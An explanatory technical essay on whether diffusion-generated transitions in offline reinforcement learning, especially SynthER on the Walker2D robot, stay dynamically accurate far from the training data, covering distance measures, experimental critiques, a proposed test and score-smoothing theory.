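# Synthetic transitions far from the training data: when learned dynamics models remain accurate

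## Transitions, generative models and distance from the data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act from rewards. It learns from transitions, each of which records the agent's state, the action it took, the reward it received and the next state. Collecting transitions on a real robot is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers train models on the transitions they have and use them to generate more. Some generated transitions lie far from any in the training data. In *Synthetic Experience Replay*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023) reported that such distant samples still agreed closely with the simulator, which they took as a sign of strong generalisation. Whether it is one depends a good deal on how "far" is defined.

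### One step of a walking robot

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines as a tuple (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ). S and A are the sets of states and actions. T(s'|s, a) is the probability of each next state s', and d₀ is the distribution of starting states. The function r(s, a) gives the reward, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π(a|s) assigns probabilities to actions in each state, and the goal of learning is to find a policy with a high expected discounted sum of rewards.

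A common test case is a simulated two-legged robot that walks in a vertical plane. According to Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the simulator's documentation, the state consists of 17 numbers, of which eight give the torso's height and the angles of the body parts and nine give velocities. The state omits the horizontal position, which doesn't affect the dynamics on a flat floor. An action is six torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. The simulator applies them for 0.008 seconds and returns the next state. The reward is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a thousandth of the action's squared length. The episode ends early if the torso's height leaves the interval from 0.8 to 2.0 metres or its tilt exceeds one radian, and a flag in the transition can record this. A transition with the state, action, reward, next state and flag has 42 numbers.

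An agent that learns online alternates between acting in the environment and updating its policy. Many such agents also keep old transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, which is called experience replay. In offline reinforcement learning, some policy, possibly an unknown one, collects a dataset once, and the agent trains on it without interacting with the environment.

The policy that collected the data is the behaviour policy, and the distribution of transitions it produces is the behaviour distribution. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes where each part of a recorded transition comes from: the action from the behaviour policy, the state from the distribution of states that policy visits, the next state from the dynamics, and the reward from the reward function. The dynamics and the reward function do not depend on the policy. A different policy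 would have visited other states and taken other actions, but the same action in the same state would have had the same effect.

A single dataset often comes from several policies. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the "medium-replay" datasets in D4RL, a widely used benchmark collection, were made. The collectors trained a policy to a middling level of performance and kept every transition that entered the replay buffer along the way. The behaviour distribution therefore includes both falls from early training and a passable gait. *D4RL* (2020) lists 100,930 transitions for the walker's medium-replay dataset, about thirteen and a half minutes of simulated time. Lu and colleagues apparently used a larger copy, which they put at 12.6 million numbers, or 300,000 transitions of 42 numbers each.

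### Forward models and joint generators

There are two main ways to produce new transitions from a dataset like this. The first uses a forward model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, usually with the reward. To generate data, one starts from a recorded state, lets the current policy choose an action, and predicts s', which may then become the next starting point. Errors build up along such a chain. Campa, Das and Das (2026) note in *FaST* that methods of this kind therefore keep their chains between one and five steps long.

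A joint transition generator receives nothing except random noise and produces the state, action, reward and next state together. The identity that Campa and colleagues start from shows how much more it has to learn:

Pr(s, a, s', r, d) = Pr(s) · Pr(a|s) · Pr(s'|s, a) · Pr(r|s, a, s') · Pr(d|s, a, s', r)

Here d is the end-of-episode flag. A forward model covers the third factor and perhaps the fourth. A joint generator must also get the first two right, so it has to generate states the robot could be in and actions the behaviour policy might have taken there. It needs no real starting state, and because each sample is a single step, errors cannot accumulate from one step to the next. Lu and colleagues write that its samples follow the distribution of the data exactly, but this would be true only of a perfect generator.

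An imperfect generative model can fail in two ways. First, it can produce an impossible state. The walker starts each episode standing with its torso at a height of about 1.25 metres and all joint angles near zero. A generated state with the same straight legs but a height of 0.9 metres would put the feet some 35 centimetres under the floor, even though each value is ordinary on its own. Second, the model can pair a possible state with the wrong next state. If the torso is turning at 2 radians per second, its angle should change by roughly 0.016 radians in one step, so the physics would not produce a next state in which it has changed by 0.1 radians.

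The usual check is dynamics error, the squared difference between the generated next state and the one the simulator returns for the same state s and action a. It is meant to detect wrong next states, but it can miss an impossible s, because a simulator will compute some next state from most coordinates loaded into it.

Dynamics error also has to be read against how much the state changes in one step. The state changes very little in eight milliseconds, so a model that merely copied s into s' would already look accurate. Campa and colleagues report that, for a one-legged system similar to the walker, a single network explained 99.3% of the variance in the next state but only 83% of the variance in the change from s to s'.

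### How a diffusion model draws a transition

Lu and colleagues' SynthER is a joint generator built on a diffusion model, the type of generative model best known for image synthesis. Its diffusion recipe comes from *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022). Here x is a whole transition, with each continuous coordinate rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

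1. Add noise. Take a recorded transition y and add independent Gaussian noise n of standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Doing this to the whole data distribution gives a blurred distribution p(x; σ). For small σ it is nearly the original, and for a σ far above the spread of the data it is practically pure noise.

2. Train a denoiser. A neural network D receives the noisy vector and the value of σ and tries to return the clean one, with the squared error ‖D(y + n; σ) − y‖² as its loss. The best possible answer under this loss is the average of all clean transitions that could have led to the noisy vector, weighted by how likely each is.

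3. Recover the score. The score is the gradient of log p(x; σ), the direction in which the density rises fastest. Each clean candidate y contributes a Gaussian bump to p(x; σ), and the gradient of that bump's logarithm is (y − x)/σ². Averaging over the candidates with the same weights as in step 2 gives (D(x; σ) − x)/σ². So a network that can only remove noise also supplies the score, up to a known factor.

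4. Integrate back from noise. Draw a starting vector of pure noise at the largest σ and follow the equation dx/dσ = (x − D(x; σ))/σ down to σ = 0. In the simplest numerical scheme, a step from σ to a smaller σ' moves x towards the denoiser's current guess by the fraction 1 − σ'/σ of the remaining way. Going from 10 to 9 covers a tenth of it.

Karras and colleagues improve on the simple scheme by evaluating the network a second time in each step, and they describe a variant that adds a little fresh noise during sampling. Lu and colleagues use that variant for the walker, with 128 steps from σ = 80 down to 0.002. The model outputs a continuous number for the end-of-episode flag, which they round to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0.5.

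This procedure denoises all 42 numbers together and never computes s' from s and a. Whether the numbers are consistent with one another depends on how steeply the learned density falls for inconsistent combinations. With a finite dataset, a perfect denoiser would turn every sample into a recorded transition, so the model can generate new transitions only because an imperfect network smooths the score.

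### The transition relation

Agreement between the parts of a transition can be described geometrically. If the dynamics are deterministic, then s' = f(s, a) for some function f, and the transition relation is the graph of f, the set of all triples (s, a, f(s, a)). Campa and colleagues call the simulators behind these benchmarks near-deterministic, so determinism is a close approximation here.

A triple (s, a, s') has 2 dim(s) + dim(a) coordinates, but only dim(s) + dim(a) are free in a valid transition, because s and a determine s'. For the walker, 23 of the 40 coordinates are free. From any valid transition, there are 23 independent directions in which a small move can stay valid, and any move in the remaining 17 violates the dynamics.

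As a simple example, suppose an action a moves a cart a metres along a long straight track, from position s to s' = s + a. The correct transitions (s, a, s') form a tilted plane in three dimensions. Suppose also that the data contain the transition (2.0, 0.6, 2.6) and no position beyond 10. The generated transition (14, 0.5, 14.5) is metres away from every recorded one but correct, while (2.0, 0.6, 2.9) is only 0.3 away from a recorded one but wrong by 0.3. The dynamics error, before squaring, is the distance off the plane in the s' direction, regardless of how far along the plane the transition is from the data. The distance to the nearest recorded transition combines distance along the plane with distance off it.

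A dataset covers only part of the relation, usually a thin part. A deterministic behaviour policy would make the action a function of the state, removing another six of the walker's 23 free coordinates. Campa and colleagues also observe that the visited states concentrate near a surface of fewer than 17 dimensions, because positions and velocities in a mechanical system are correlated.

### Three kinds of distance

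A transition within the relation can be far from the data for different reasons. Suppose the controller that collected the cart data always pushed towards the middle of the stretch from 0 to 10, choosing shifts between 0 and 1 below 5 and shifts between −1 and 0 above 5. The support of the behaviour distribution, the region where it has any probability, then consists of two rectangles in the plane of s and a. They fill half of the box spanned by the ranges of s and a.

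| Generated pair (s, a) | Nearest recorded pair | Distance | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.6) | (2.0, 0.6) | 0.5 | gap in the data |
| (4.9, −0.1) | (5.1, −0.1) | 0.2 | new combination |
| (10.1, −0.5) | (9.9, −0.5) | 0.2 | out of range |

The controller might well have produced the pair (2.5, 0.6) but happened not to, and more data from the same controller would fill the gap. Both numbers in (4.9, −0.1) are familiar, but the controller never pushed left from below 5, so more data from it would never contain the pair. The position 10.1 is beyond any the controller reached. In this example, the most harmless of the three cases has the largest distance, so distance alone does not identify the kind of case.

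*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) formalises these ideas. It defines the joint training support as the set of combinations of state factors and actions that occur in training, and the combinatorial space as the product of the separate supports, which is the whole box in the cart example. New combinations are those in the combinatorial space but outside the joint support. The paper's standard example is Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target. Experts far from the block nearly always move towards it, so the training data include distant positions and every direction of movement, but hardly any moves away from the block from a distance. A task that asks the agent to avoid the block consists largely of such moves. The paper also points out that two models can agree everywhere on the joint support and still disagree outside it, so accuracy on the training distribution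 cannot show which of them is right about new combinations.

In practice these borders are not sharp, because many behaviour policies choose actions with some randomness. Hardly any combination has a probability of exactly zero, so researchers have to set a threshold. Nam and colleagues estimate the density of the training data and treat a point as covered if its density exceeds that of the sparsest 1% of training points. A generator's design can also prevent one kind of distance but allow another. The state model of Campa and colleagues maps every state coordinate back into its observed range, so it cannot generate an out-of-range state, but it can still combine in-range values in ways that don't occur in the data.

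### Fresh draws can be far away too

Gaps in the data are small for the cart, but with 42 coordinates they are nearly everywhere, and a new transition from the same policies can lie far from every recorded one.

The convex hull of a dataset is the smallest convex body that contains all the data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the common definition that a point inside the hull is interpolation and a point outside it is extrapolation. It cites a theorem that, for points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero as d grows unless N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 42 that expression is about 50,000, but the theorem describes a limit, so this is at most an order-of-magnitude estimate. Real data show the same pattern. In random projections of MNIST,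 a collection of handwritten digits, 83% of the test images lay inside the hull of the 50,000 training images in 10 dimensions, 12% in 20 and none in 30, although nobody would call these test images out of distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that points tend to fall outside the hull in high dimensions because most of a body's volume is close to its boundary.

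The low dimension of the transition relation does not in itself make new transitions more likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues show, using data on a one-dimensional curve, that this likelihood depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. A curved surface can bend through all the dimensions around it, so the smallest such subspace can be the whole space.

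The low dimension helps reduce the distance to the nearest recorded transition, but that distance still shrinks slowly as data are added. If the data fill a k-dimensional region, the typical distance from a new draw to its nearest neighbour among N recorded points shrinks like N^(−1/k). With k = 23, halving the distance takes 2²³ (more than eight million) times as much data. The walker's data probably fill fewer dimensions, but even k = 10 would require about a thousand times as much.

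A fresh independent draw from the behaviour distribution has at most a 2/(N + 1) chance of falling outside the recorded range of any given coordinate. With 100,000 recorded transitions and 42 coordinates, it falls outside the range of at least one coordinate in fewer than one case in a thousand. If a generator's samples do so much more often, they have probably left the behaviour distribution. A large distance to the nearest recorded transition is much weaker evidence of this, unless one also knows that distance for held-out real transitions.

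## The claim that distant samples remain accurate, and how it was measured

Lu and colleagues base the claim on a single scatter plot. They made it to find out why policies trained on SynthER's output had done much better than policies trained on data enlarged by simple hand-designed changes, such as adding noise to the recorded states. They compared how far each kind of new data lay from the recorded transitions and how well it agreed with the simulator.

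### The experiment

They kept a random 15% of the transitions in the walker's medium-replay dataset. If the full dataset holds 300,000 transitions, as their figures imply, the subset had about 45,000. They trained a diffusion model on this subset for 100,000 steps. The denoiser is a residual multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers in which each layer adds its output to its input. It has six layers of 1,024 units and about 6 million parameters, roughly three times the number of values in the subset.

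For comparison, they used additive Gaussian noise, which they write as N(0, 0.1). This method had given the best policies of the hand-designed methods they tried on this subset.

For every new transition, the paper computes two numbers. The first is the straight-line (L2) distance to the nearest transition in the subset, which the paper treats as a measure of diversity. The second is the dynamics error, which in this experiment is the mean squared error over both the next state and the reward.

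SynthER's transitions mostly lay further from the subset than the noisy ones, and their distances varied much more, yet they matched the simulator far better. Lu and colleagues stress that this held "even for datapoints that are far away from the training data". They conclude that SynthER achieved "a high level of generalization" and can generate "novel, diverse, yet dynamically accurate data".

A network of that size could have memorised the subset, but the distances show that SynthER did more than that, and the low errors show that it learned a good deal about how s, a and s' fit together. The evidence for strong generalisation far from the data is weaker, because the experiment leaves open what "far" means and compares SynthER with a method that is easy to beat.

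### What counts as far

Lu and colleagues give no unit for the distance and don't say whether they computed it in the diffusion model's rescaled coordinates or in the simulator's own. The README for their code has commands for training and sampling but none for making this plot.

A distance measured in the simulator's own units gives a difference of 0.1 metres in torso height the same weight as a difference of 0.1 radians per second in ankle speed. Lowering a standing walker by 0.1 metres puts its feet in the floor, while such a small change in ankle speed has little effect. Joint speeds also vary over a much wider range than heights and angles, so they would probably dominate the distance.

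It is also unclear which components of the transition the distance includes. If it includes s', an error in s' is enough to move the transition away from the data. In the cart example, the wrong transition (2.0, 0.6, 2.9) was 0.3 from a recorded one only because of its error. Distance would then partly measure error, so large distances would tend to come with large errors. This would work against the claim, so low errors for SynthER on such a plot would be somewhat more impressive. A distance over s and a alone avoids the problem.

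Recorded transitions probably lie close together in the common phases of the gait and far apart in rare falls, which would help explain the wide spread of SynthER's distances. Any generator that reproduces both steps and falls will produce small distances for the steps and large ones for the falls.

Additive noise cannot produce such a spread. If each of k coordinates receives independent noise of standard deviation σ, the length of the noise vector is close to σ√k and varies by only about 0.7σ. For the walker's 17 state coordinates, the length is about 4.1σ. The distance to the nearest recorded transition can't be larger than this length, because the transition that received the noise is itself in the dataset. So adding noise produces a narrow band of distances, and the experimenter sets its location by choosing σ.

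The amount of noise used in experiments varies widely. *GTA* (2024), a paper on generating whole trajectories for offline reinforcement learning, includes a noise baseline with a parameter of 0.0003 instead of 0.1. Noise that small would leave the new transitions very close to the recorded ones, and most of them would agree with the simulator almost perfectly. SynthER's transitions would still be farther from the recorded data, but they would probably be less accurate than the baseline's.

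### Noise is easy to beat

Adding noise to a recorded transition does not use the dynamics. How much damage the noise does depends on whether s and s' receive the same draw. In their appendix, Lu and colleagues define additive noise as adding ε to both, but they don't state whether the draw is shared.

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. The simulator returns approximately s' + Jε when started from s + ε. If the same ε was added to s', the error is (I − J)ε, where I is the identity matrix. If a separate draw ε' was added to s', the error is ε' − Jε.

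The walker's state changes little in eight milliseconds, so J should be close to the identity as long as the motion is smooth. In that case, a shared noise draw almost cancels, while separate draws leave a squared error of about 2σ² per coordinate, wherever the transition lies. This error is 0.02 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.2 if it has a variance of 0.1.

Even a shared draw causes errors where the motion isn't smooth. If it lowers a standing walker by five centimetres, the feet end up in the floor, and the simulator's contact forces push them out, which changes the velocities abruptly. The noise also leaves the recorded reward unchanged, although the true reward depends on forward speed and rises by about 0.3 if the noise adds 0.3 metres per second.

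The plot would have looked very different with another hand-designed method that Lu and colleagues tried, "dynamics noise", which multiplies the change from s to s' by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. This leaves s and a unchanged, so the distance over s and a is zero. The squared error in the next state averages one-twelfth of the squared change from s to s', so it is small whenever the state changes little in a single step. The method would therefore look accurate on this measure even though it is designed to violate the dynamics.

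Other learned generators would have been more informative opponents. Elsewhere in the paper, Lu and colleagues compare their diffusion model with a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN), two older kinds of generative model, on data from a simulated running robot. They score how well each model reproduces the distribution of single coordinates and the correlations between pairs of them:

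| Model | Single coordinates | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| VAE | 0.942 | 0.979 |
| GAN | 0.959 | 0.981 |

The gaps look modest, but policies trained on VAE or GAN output did far worse. Scores computed on one or two coordinates at a time can miss a next state that doesn't follow from s and a as a whole. Plotting dynamics error against distance for all three models could have shown whether accuracy far from the training data is specific to diffusion or common to learned generators.

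### Two later measurements

*Diffusion Model is an Effective Planner and Data Synthesizer for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurement for a simulated robot arm. Its generator, MTDiff-s, is a diffusion model with a transformer as its denoiser. It produces short sequences of states, actions and rewards for many manipulation tasks, and a short expert demonstration specifies the task. MTDiff-s was trained on 45 tasks.

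They compared it with two methods that modify recorded states. RAD multiplies a state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The version of S4RL they used moves a state a small step along the gradient of a learned value function. The error is computed on the next state but not the reward, and both columns are averages.

| Method | Distance from the data | Dynamics error |
|---|---|---|
| S4RL | 0.4024 | 0.0001 |
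| MTDiff-s | 0.4552 | 0.0174 |
| RAD | 0.4617 | 0.0641 |

MTDiff-s samples are almost as far from the data as RAD samples, with little more than a quarter of the error. This agrees with the SynthER result. However, S4RL's error is 174 times smaller than MTDiff-s's, while its distance is only 12% smaller. He et al. attribute S4RL's accuracy to its samples being close to the recorded points, and say their own model significantly improves coverage. A difference of 0.05 in average distance is weak evidence of such an improvement.

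The distance of 0.40 for S4RL is puzzling. If every modified state stays within a small ball around a recorded one, its distance to the nearest recorded transition should be tiny. Perhaps the steps along the gradient were larger than the description suggests, or perhaps distances were measured to a sample of the dataset that lacked most of the transitions S4RL had modified. In the second case, 0.40 would be roughly the distance between a real transition and its nearest neighbor, and MTDiff-s would lie only 13% further out than real data. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

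A second repeat stays with the walker. Huang, Wu and Boulet (2024), in *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a generator called GODA on top of SynthER. It takes a desired future reward as an extra input. They also wrote down the definitions that the original experiment had left open: distance covers s and a, and error covers s' and r. They report the following values for three of the walker's datasets:

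| Dataset | SynthER: error | SynthER: distance | GODA: error | GODA: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 2.7 ± 5.7 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 1.9 ± 2.9 | 2.4 ± 0.6 |
| medium-replay | 0.5 ± 1.7 | 1.6 ± 0.9 | 0.4 ± 1.1 | 1.7 ± 0.7 |
| medium | 0.3 ± 1.0 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 0.3 ± 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.6 |

Across datasets, SynthER's average error rises with average distance. The same may not hold within a single dataset, because the datasets differ in other ways. Under a random policy, for example, the walker spends much of its time falling, which may be harder to predict than walking. The GODA columns also show that distance alone doesn't determine the error. On the random dataset, GODA's samples lie further out than SynthER's but are more accurate on average.

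The spreads are more informative than the averages. Errors can't be negative, so if the ± values are standard deviations over samples, a spread more than three times the mean requires a small number of very large errors. For example, an average of 0.5 with a spread of 1.7 would arise if 8% of the samples had an error of about 6.3 and the rest had none. SynthER's output could then be accurate for the great majority of samples and badly wrong for a few. It matters whether those few are the distant ones, but this can't be determined from averages.

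Newer comparisons with SynthER tend to use other measures. In November 2026, Campa and colleagues compared the returns of trained policies and the speed of generation. They describe returns as the usual way to evaluate such generators, which may be why so few researchers have repeated the distance measurement.

### The missing control

Lu and colleagues could have made a much better comparison with the roughly 255,000 real transitions, 85% of the dataset, that they withheld. These obey the dynamics by definition, and they also lie at some distance from the 45,000 that the model was trained on. Lu and colleagues don't report that distance, so one can't tell whether SynthER's samples are unusually far from the training data or only as far as any new transition from the same policies would be.

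Nearest-neighbour distances grow slowly as data are removed. If the data fill d dimensions, keeping 15% of the points multiplies the typical distance by roughly (1/0.15)^(1/d). For d = 23, the number of state and action coordinates together, the factor is 1.09. A new real transition would then be almost as far from the full dataset as from the small subset, and "far from the training data" would describe nearly every transition the walker makes. The effective dimension of the data may be lower, which would make the factor larger. It is 1.21 for d = 10 and 1.46 for d = 5.

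Lu and colleagues removed single transitions at random, not whole episodes, so most withheld transitions still have close neighbours in the training set. In the middle of an episode, there is a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) that the training set kept at least one of the two transitions before or the two after a withheld one. The nearest kept transition is 3.6 steps away on average, or 29 milliseconds. Each state also occurs twice in the data, as the next state of one transition and the starting state of the following one, so for 28% of the withheld transitions, the exact s or the exact s' is still in the training set as part of a neighbouring transition.

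Where the motion is smooth, a model can fill gaps of this kind by interpolating between moments of the same movement. Actions are harder to interpolate, because the policy may have added random exploration to each one separately. Even so, few gaps would be easier to fill, and withholding whole episodes would have left larger ones.

The published plot does not show whether SynthER's samples are about as far from the training data as the withheld transitions are, or clearly farther. If the distances match, the samples look like fresh draws from the behaviour distribution, and their low error means that the model fills gaps well. That is useful for training policies, but it isn't generalisation beyond the behaviour distribution. If SynthER's distances are clearly larger, many samples have probably left the distribution, and low errors among them would be much stronger evidence of generalisation.

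### What the error can hide

Measuring dynamics error requires resetting the simulator to a generated state, and some states are easier to predict from than others. A walker in mid-air moves under gravity and its own joint torques, without the abrupt forces of a foot hitting the floor. If a generator's distant samples were mostly airborne and its close ones mostly in contact with the ground, the error could fall with distance for reasons unrelated to generalisation. An airborne pose that no policy could reach would also pass the test.

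The reset can exaggerate errors too. If a generated foot position is slightly too low, the simulator's contact forces may change the velocities a lot, even though the generated s' would have been about right for the state the model was approximating. Actions can cause a similar mismatch. If a generator outputs a torque of 1.1 and the simulator caps it at 1, the simulator computes the next state for a different action from the one in the transition.

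Some errors may come from the recorded data. Campa and colleagues warn that when an episode ends early, the recorded s' is the state after the simulator resets, not the state that the last action led to. They leave these rows out when training their forward model. A joint generator that learns these rows accurately will produce transitions in which a fallen walker is suddenly upright, and these won't match the simulator's next state. Early endings make up less than 1% of the medium-replay data, but each could produce a large error, so they may account for part of the heavy tail in the walker results.

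Averaging over coordinates also hides whether the error is concentrated in one of them. For the walker, the error is averaged over 17 state coordinates and the reward. If the torso's height is off by 0.3 metres and everything else is right, the mean squared error is 0.09/18 = 0.005. An error of 0.07 in each of the 18 numbers gives about the same result. The height error could turn a walking robot into one that has fallen and ended its episode, while the smaller errors might make no practical difference.

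In the simulator's own units, the average is also a poor measure of error in positions and angles. A model that ignored the torso's turn of 0.016 radians in the earlier example would have a squared error of 0.00026 in that coordinate, which would be negligible in an average of 0.5. Huang and colleagues also don't specify whether their formula sums or averages over the coordinates, so the typical squared error is uncertain by a factor of 18.

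### A more decisive test

A better experiment would withhold real transitions in three different ways and train a separate generator on what remains each time.

| Kind of distance | Transitions to withhold |
|---|---|
| Gap in the data | whole episodes, chosen at random |
| New combination | all those in which the torso leans forward and the right hip's torque is positive |
| Out of range | all those with a forward speed above some limit |

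For new combinations, the training data would still include forward leans with negative torques and backward leans with positive torques. In all three cases, the withheld transitions are real examples that the model has to predict correctly.

The second control should be a forward model trained on the same remaining data. Campa and colleagues use a suitable one, which averages the predictions of several networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data to predict the change from s to s'. Its next-state predictions at the same s and a as the generator's would show how accurate an ordinary network is there. If it did as well as the diffusion model, the likely explanation would be that the dynamics are easy to learn, not that diffusion has a special ability to generalise.

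A joint generator generates its own states and actions, and few of them may fall in the withheld regions. The experimenters should therefore report the number of samples in each region along with their accuracy. To get enough cases, they could also fix s and a to those of a withheld transition and let the diffusion model fill in the rest, much as image models fill in a missing part of a picture. This test needs no simulator reset because the correct s' is already recorded. Campa and colleagues point out that joint generators can hold s and a fixed only approximately, so these results should be plotted separately from those for samples generated without fixed values.

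Free samples that are out of range are easy to identify. The density threshold of Nam and colleagues could sort the rest into gaps and new combinations, although density estimates in 23 dimensions are rough. Real transitions from withheld episodes can be used to check the threshold. If it is set so that the sparsest 1% of training points fall below it, about 99% of these transitions should count as covered.

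The distance should use only s and a, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation in the training data. For s', it is more useful to scale the error by the typical one-step change, dividing the squared error in each coordinate by that coordinate's mean squared change in the recorded data. A model that copies s into s' then scores about 1 on ordinary transitions, and a perfect model scores 0. Positions, velocities and the reward should have separate plots, as should steps with and without ground contact, and each plot should show the median and 99th percentile of the error.

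Before scoring generated data, the experimenters should run the held-out real transitions through the same simulator reset, leaving out the rows where an episode ended. The error on these transitions should be zero. If it isn't, the reset is losing information, and no generated sample can be expected to have a lower error.

The result would be a curve of error against distance for each of the three kinds, with the forward model's curve beside it. The strong form of the claim requires SynthER's error to stay low for new combinations and out-of-range states as well as for gaps. If it stayed low only for gaps, and at distances that withheld real transitions also reach, the original finding would be explained by good interpolation within the behaviour distribution.

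## Why a diffusion model can fill gaps without breaking the dynamics

SynthER generated new transitions that mostly agreed with the simulator, but its training objective doesn't explain why they were new or why they agreed. A perfect denoiser would only return recorded transitions, so every new sample comes from an error in the network's fit. These errors seem to move samples mostly in directions consistent with the dynamics, though there is no obvious reason why they should.

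Part of the explanation may be that the score is the gradient of the log density, and blurring the log density has a very different effect from blurring the density itself.

### The exact score leads back to the records

For records x₁, …, x_N with added noise of standard deviation σ, the exact score at a point x is

Σᵢ wᵢ(x) (xᵢ − x)/σ²

Each record pulls the sample towards itself with a weight wᵢ(x) proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)), and the weights add up to 1. If a half-denoised sample is 0.5 from one record and 0.6 from another, the nearer record has 1.06 times the weight of the other at σ = 1, but about 245 times at σ = 0.1. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a positive feedback in which a record gains weight as the sample moves closer to it, and so pulls harder. By the end of denoising, one record has nearly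 all the weight and the sample lands on it.

Stopping the sampler early doesn't help because, as Chen (2025) points out in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, this only returns the training data with some Gaussian noise left on it. With the exact score, a sampler that stopped at SynthER's lowest noise level, 0.002, would leave a transition about 0.013 away from a recorded one.

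Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, argue that trained networks smooth the weights given to training records, so that several nearby records still pull on the sample even at low noise. They tested this on 1,200 photographs of cats and caracals. They took 10,000 pairs of close points where two photographs both pulled on the sample, moved both points by one sampling step, and compared their distance before and after. At low noise, the exact score drove the points much further apart than the trained networks did. But a smoother score does not guarantee new samples. The standard network still copied its training photographs. With such a small dataset, they argue, the score changed sharply in only a few places, and a large network could fit them.

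### Blurring the density and blurring its logarithm

Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, study what a smoothed score does to the samples. They replace the network with a simple stand-in, the exact score averaged over a window around each point:

s̃(x) = E[∇ log p̂(x + ξ)]

Here p̂ is the density of the records with noise added, and ξ is a random displacement with mean zero. If the window has the same shape everywhere, we can take the average before the gradient, which gives s̃(x) = ∇ E[log p̂(x + ξ)]. The smoothed score is therefore the exact score of another density, proportional to exp(E[log p̂(x + ξ)]).

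Kernel density estimation, a classical method, averages the density instead of its logarithm. To sample from a kernel density estimate, one picks a record at random and adds a random displacement. Noise augmentation does the same, so the baseline in the SynthER experiment was a form of density smoothing.

Smoothing the density takes an arithmetic mean of nearby densities, while smoothing the log-density takes a geometric mean. If a window covers two places with densities of 1 and 0.000001, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.001. Density smoothing therefore spreads probability into empty regions next to the data, while log-density smoothing leaves almost none there.

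With a single record at 0, the log-density is −x²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Averaging it over a window of variance w² subtracts the constant w²/(2σ²), which disappears when the density is normalised, so the bell curve keeps its width. Smoothing the density itself would have raised the variance from σ² to σ² + w².

### Why a flat subspace survives

Farghly and colleagues prove an exact result for records on a flat subspace, defined as the set of all x with Cx = c, where the rows of C are orthonormal. The matrix P = I − CᵀC projects a displacement onto the directions within the subspace. Their Proposition 3.1 states that smoothing the log-density with displacements ξ gives the same result as smoothing it with Pξ, so the part of ξ perpendicular to the subspace has no effect.

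The proof uses the LogSumExp function, LSE(r₁, …, r_N) = log(exp r₁ + … + exp r_N). Adding q to every input adds q to the output.

1. The noisy density is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one per record. Its logarithm at the displaced point x + ξ is therefore LSE over i of −‖x + ξ − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²), plus a constant.

2. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to a record splits into a part within the subspace and a part perpendicular to it: ‖x + ξ − xᵢ‖² = ‖P(x + ξ − xᵢ)‖² + ‖C(x + ξ) − c‖². The second part is the same for every record, because Cxᵢ = c for all of them.

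3. A term shared by all inputs can move outside the LSE. So log p̂(x + ξ) equals LSE over i of −‖P(x + ξ − xᵢ)‖²/(2σ²), minus ‖C(x + ξ) − c‖²/(2σ²), plus a constant.

4. Now average over ξ. The LSE term contains only Pξ. The average of the perpendicular term is ‖Cx − c‖²/(2σ²) plus E‖Cξ‖²/(2σ²), since ξ has mean zero. The extra piece does not depend on x, so normalisation removes it.

The density perpendicular to the subspace remains a Gaussian of width σ, however wide the window is. This Gaussian collapses onto the subspace as sampling reduces σ to zero. Within the subspace, smoothing blurs the boundaries between regions where samples move toward different records, so samples can end up between records.

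Smoothing the score leaves its perpendicular part unchanged, because that part is proportional to the distance from the subspace, and averaging a linear function over a symmetric window returns the same function. At low noise, the part along the subspace switches abruptly from one record to another, and smoothing changes that switch.

### Linear dynamics

Neither Farghly and colleagues nor Chen discusses transitions, so applying their results to dynamics is an extension. Suppose the next state is a linear function of the state and action, s' = As + Ba. The valid transitions are then the solutions of the linear equations s' − As − Ba = 0, so they form a flat subspace with dim(s) + dim(a) dimensions, and Proposition 3.1 applies directly. Score smoothing produces new states and actions, each with the correct next state. SynthER's rescaling of each coordinate doesn't change this, because a flat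 subspace stays flat when its coordinates are shifted and stretched.

The simplest case is a system without actions in which s' = 0.9s. The dataset has two records, (s, s') = (−1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9).

Kernel density estimation that adds independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 to s and s' gives s' − 0.9s a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 + 0.81) = 0.67, which is three quarters of the size of the recorded next states. Adding the same noise draw to both s and s' would reduce it to 0.05.

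Score smoothing adds nothing to s' − 0.9s, even with a window 0.5 wide in every direction. Only the noise left at the end of sampling affects it, and at SynthER's lowest noise level that noise would give it a standard deviation of 0.0027. So a diffusion model can produce transitions that are further from the records than those from noise augmentation but much closer to the simulator, which is the pattern in the SynthER plot.

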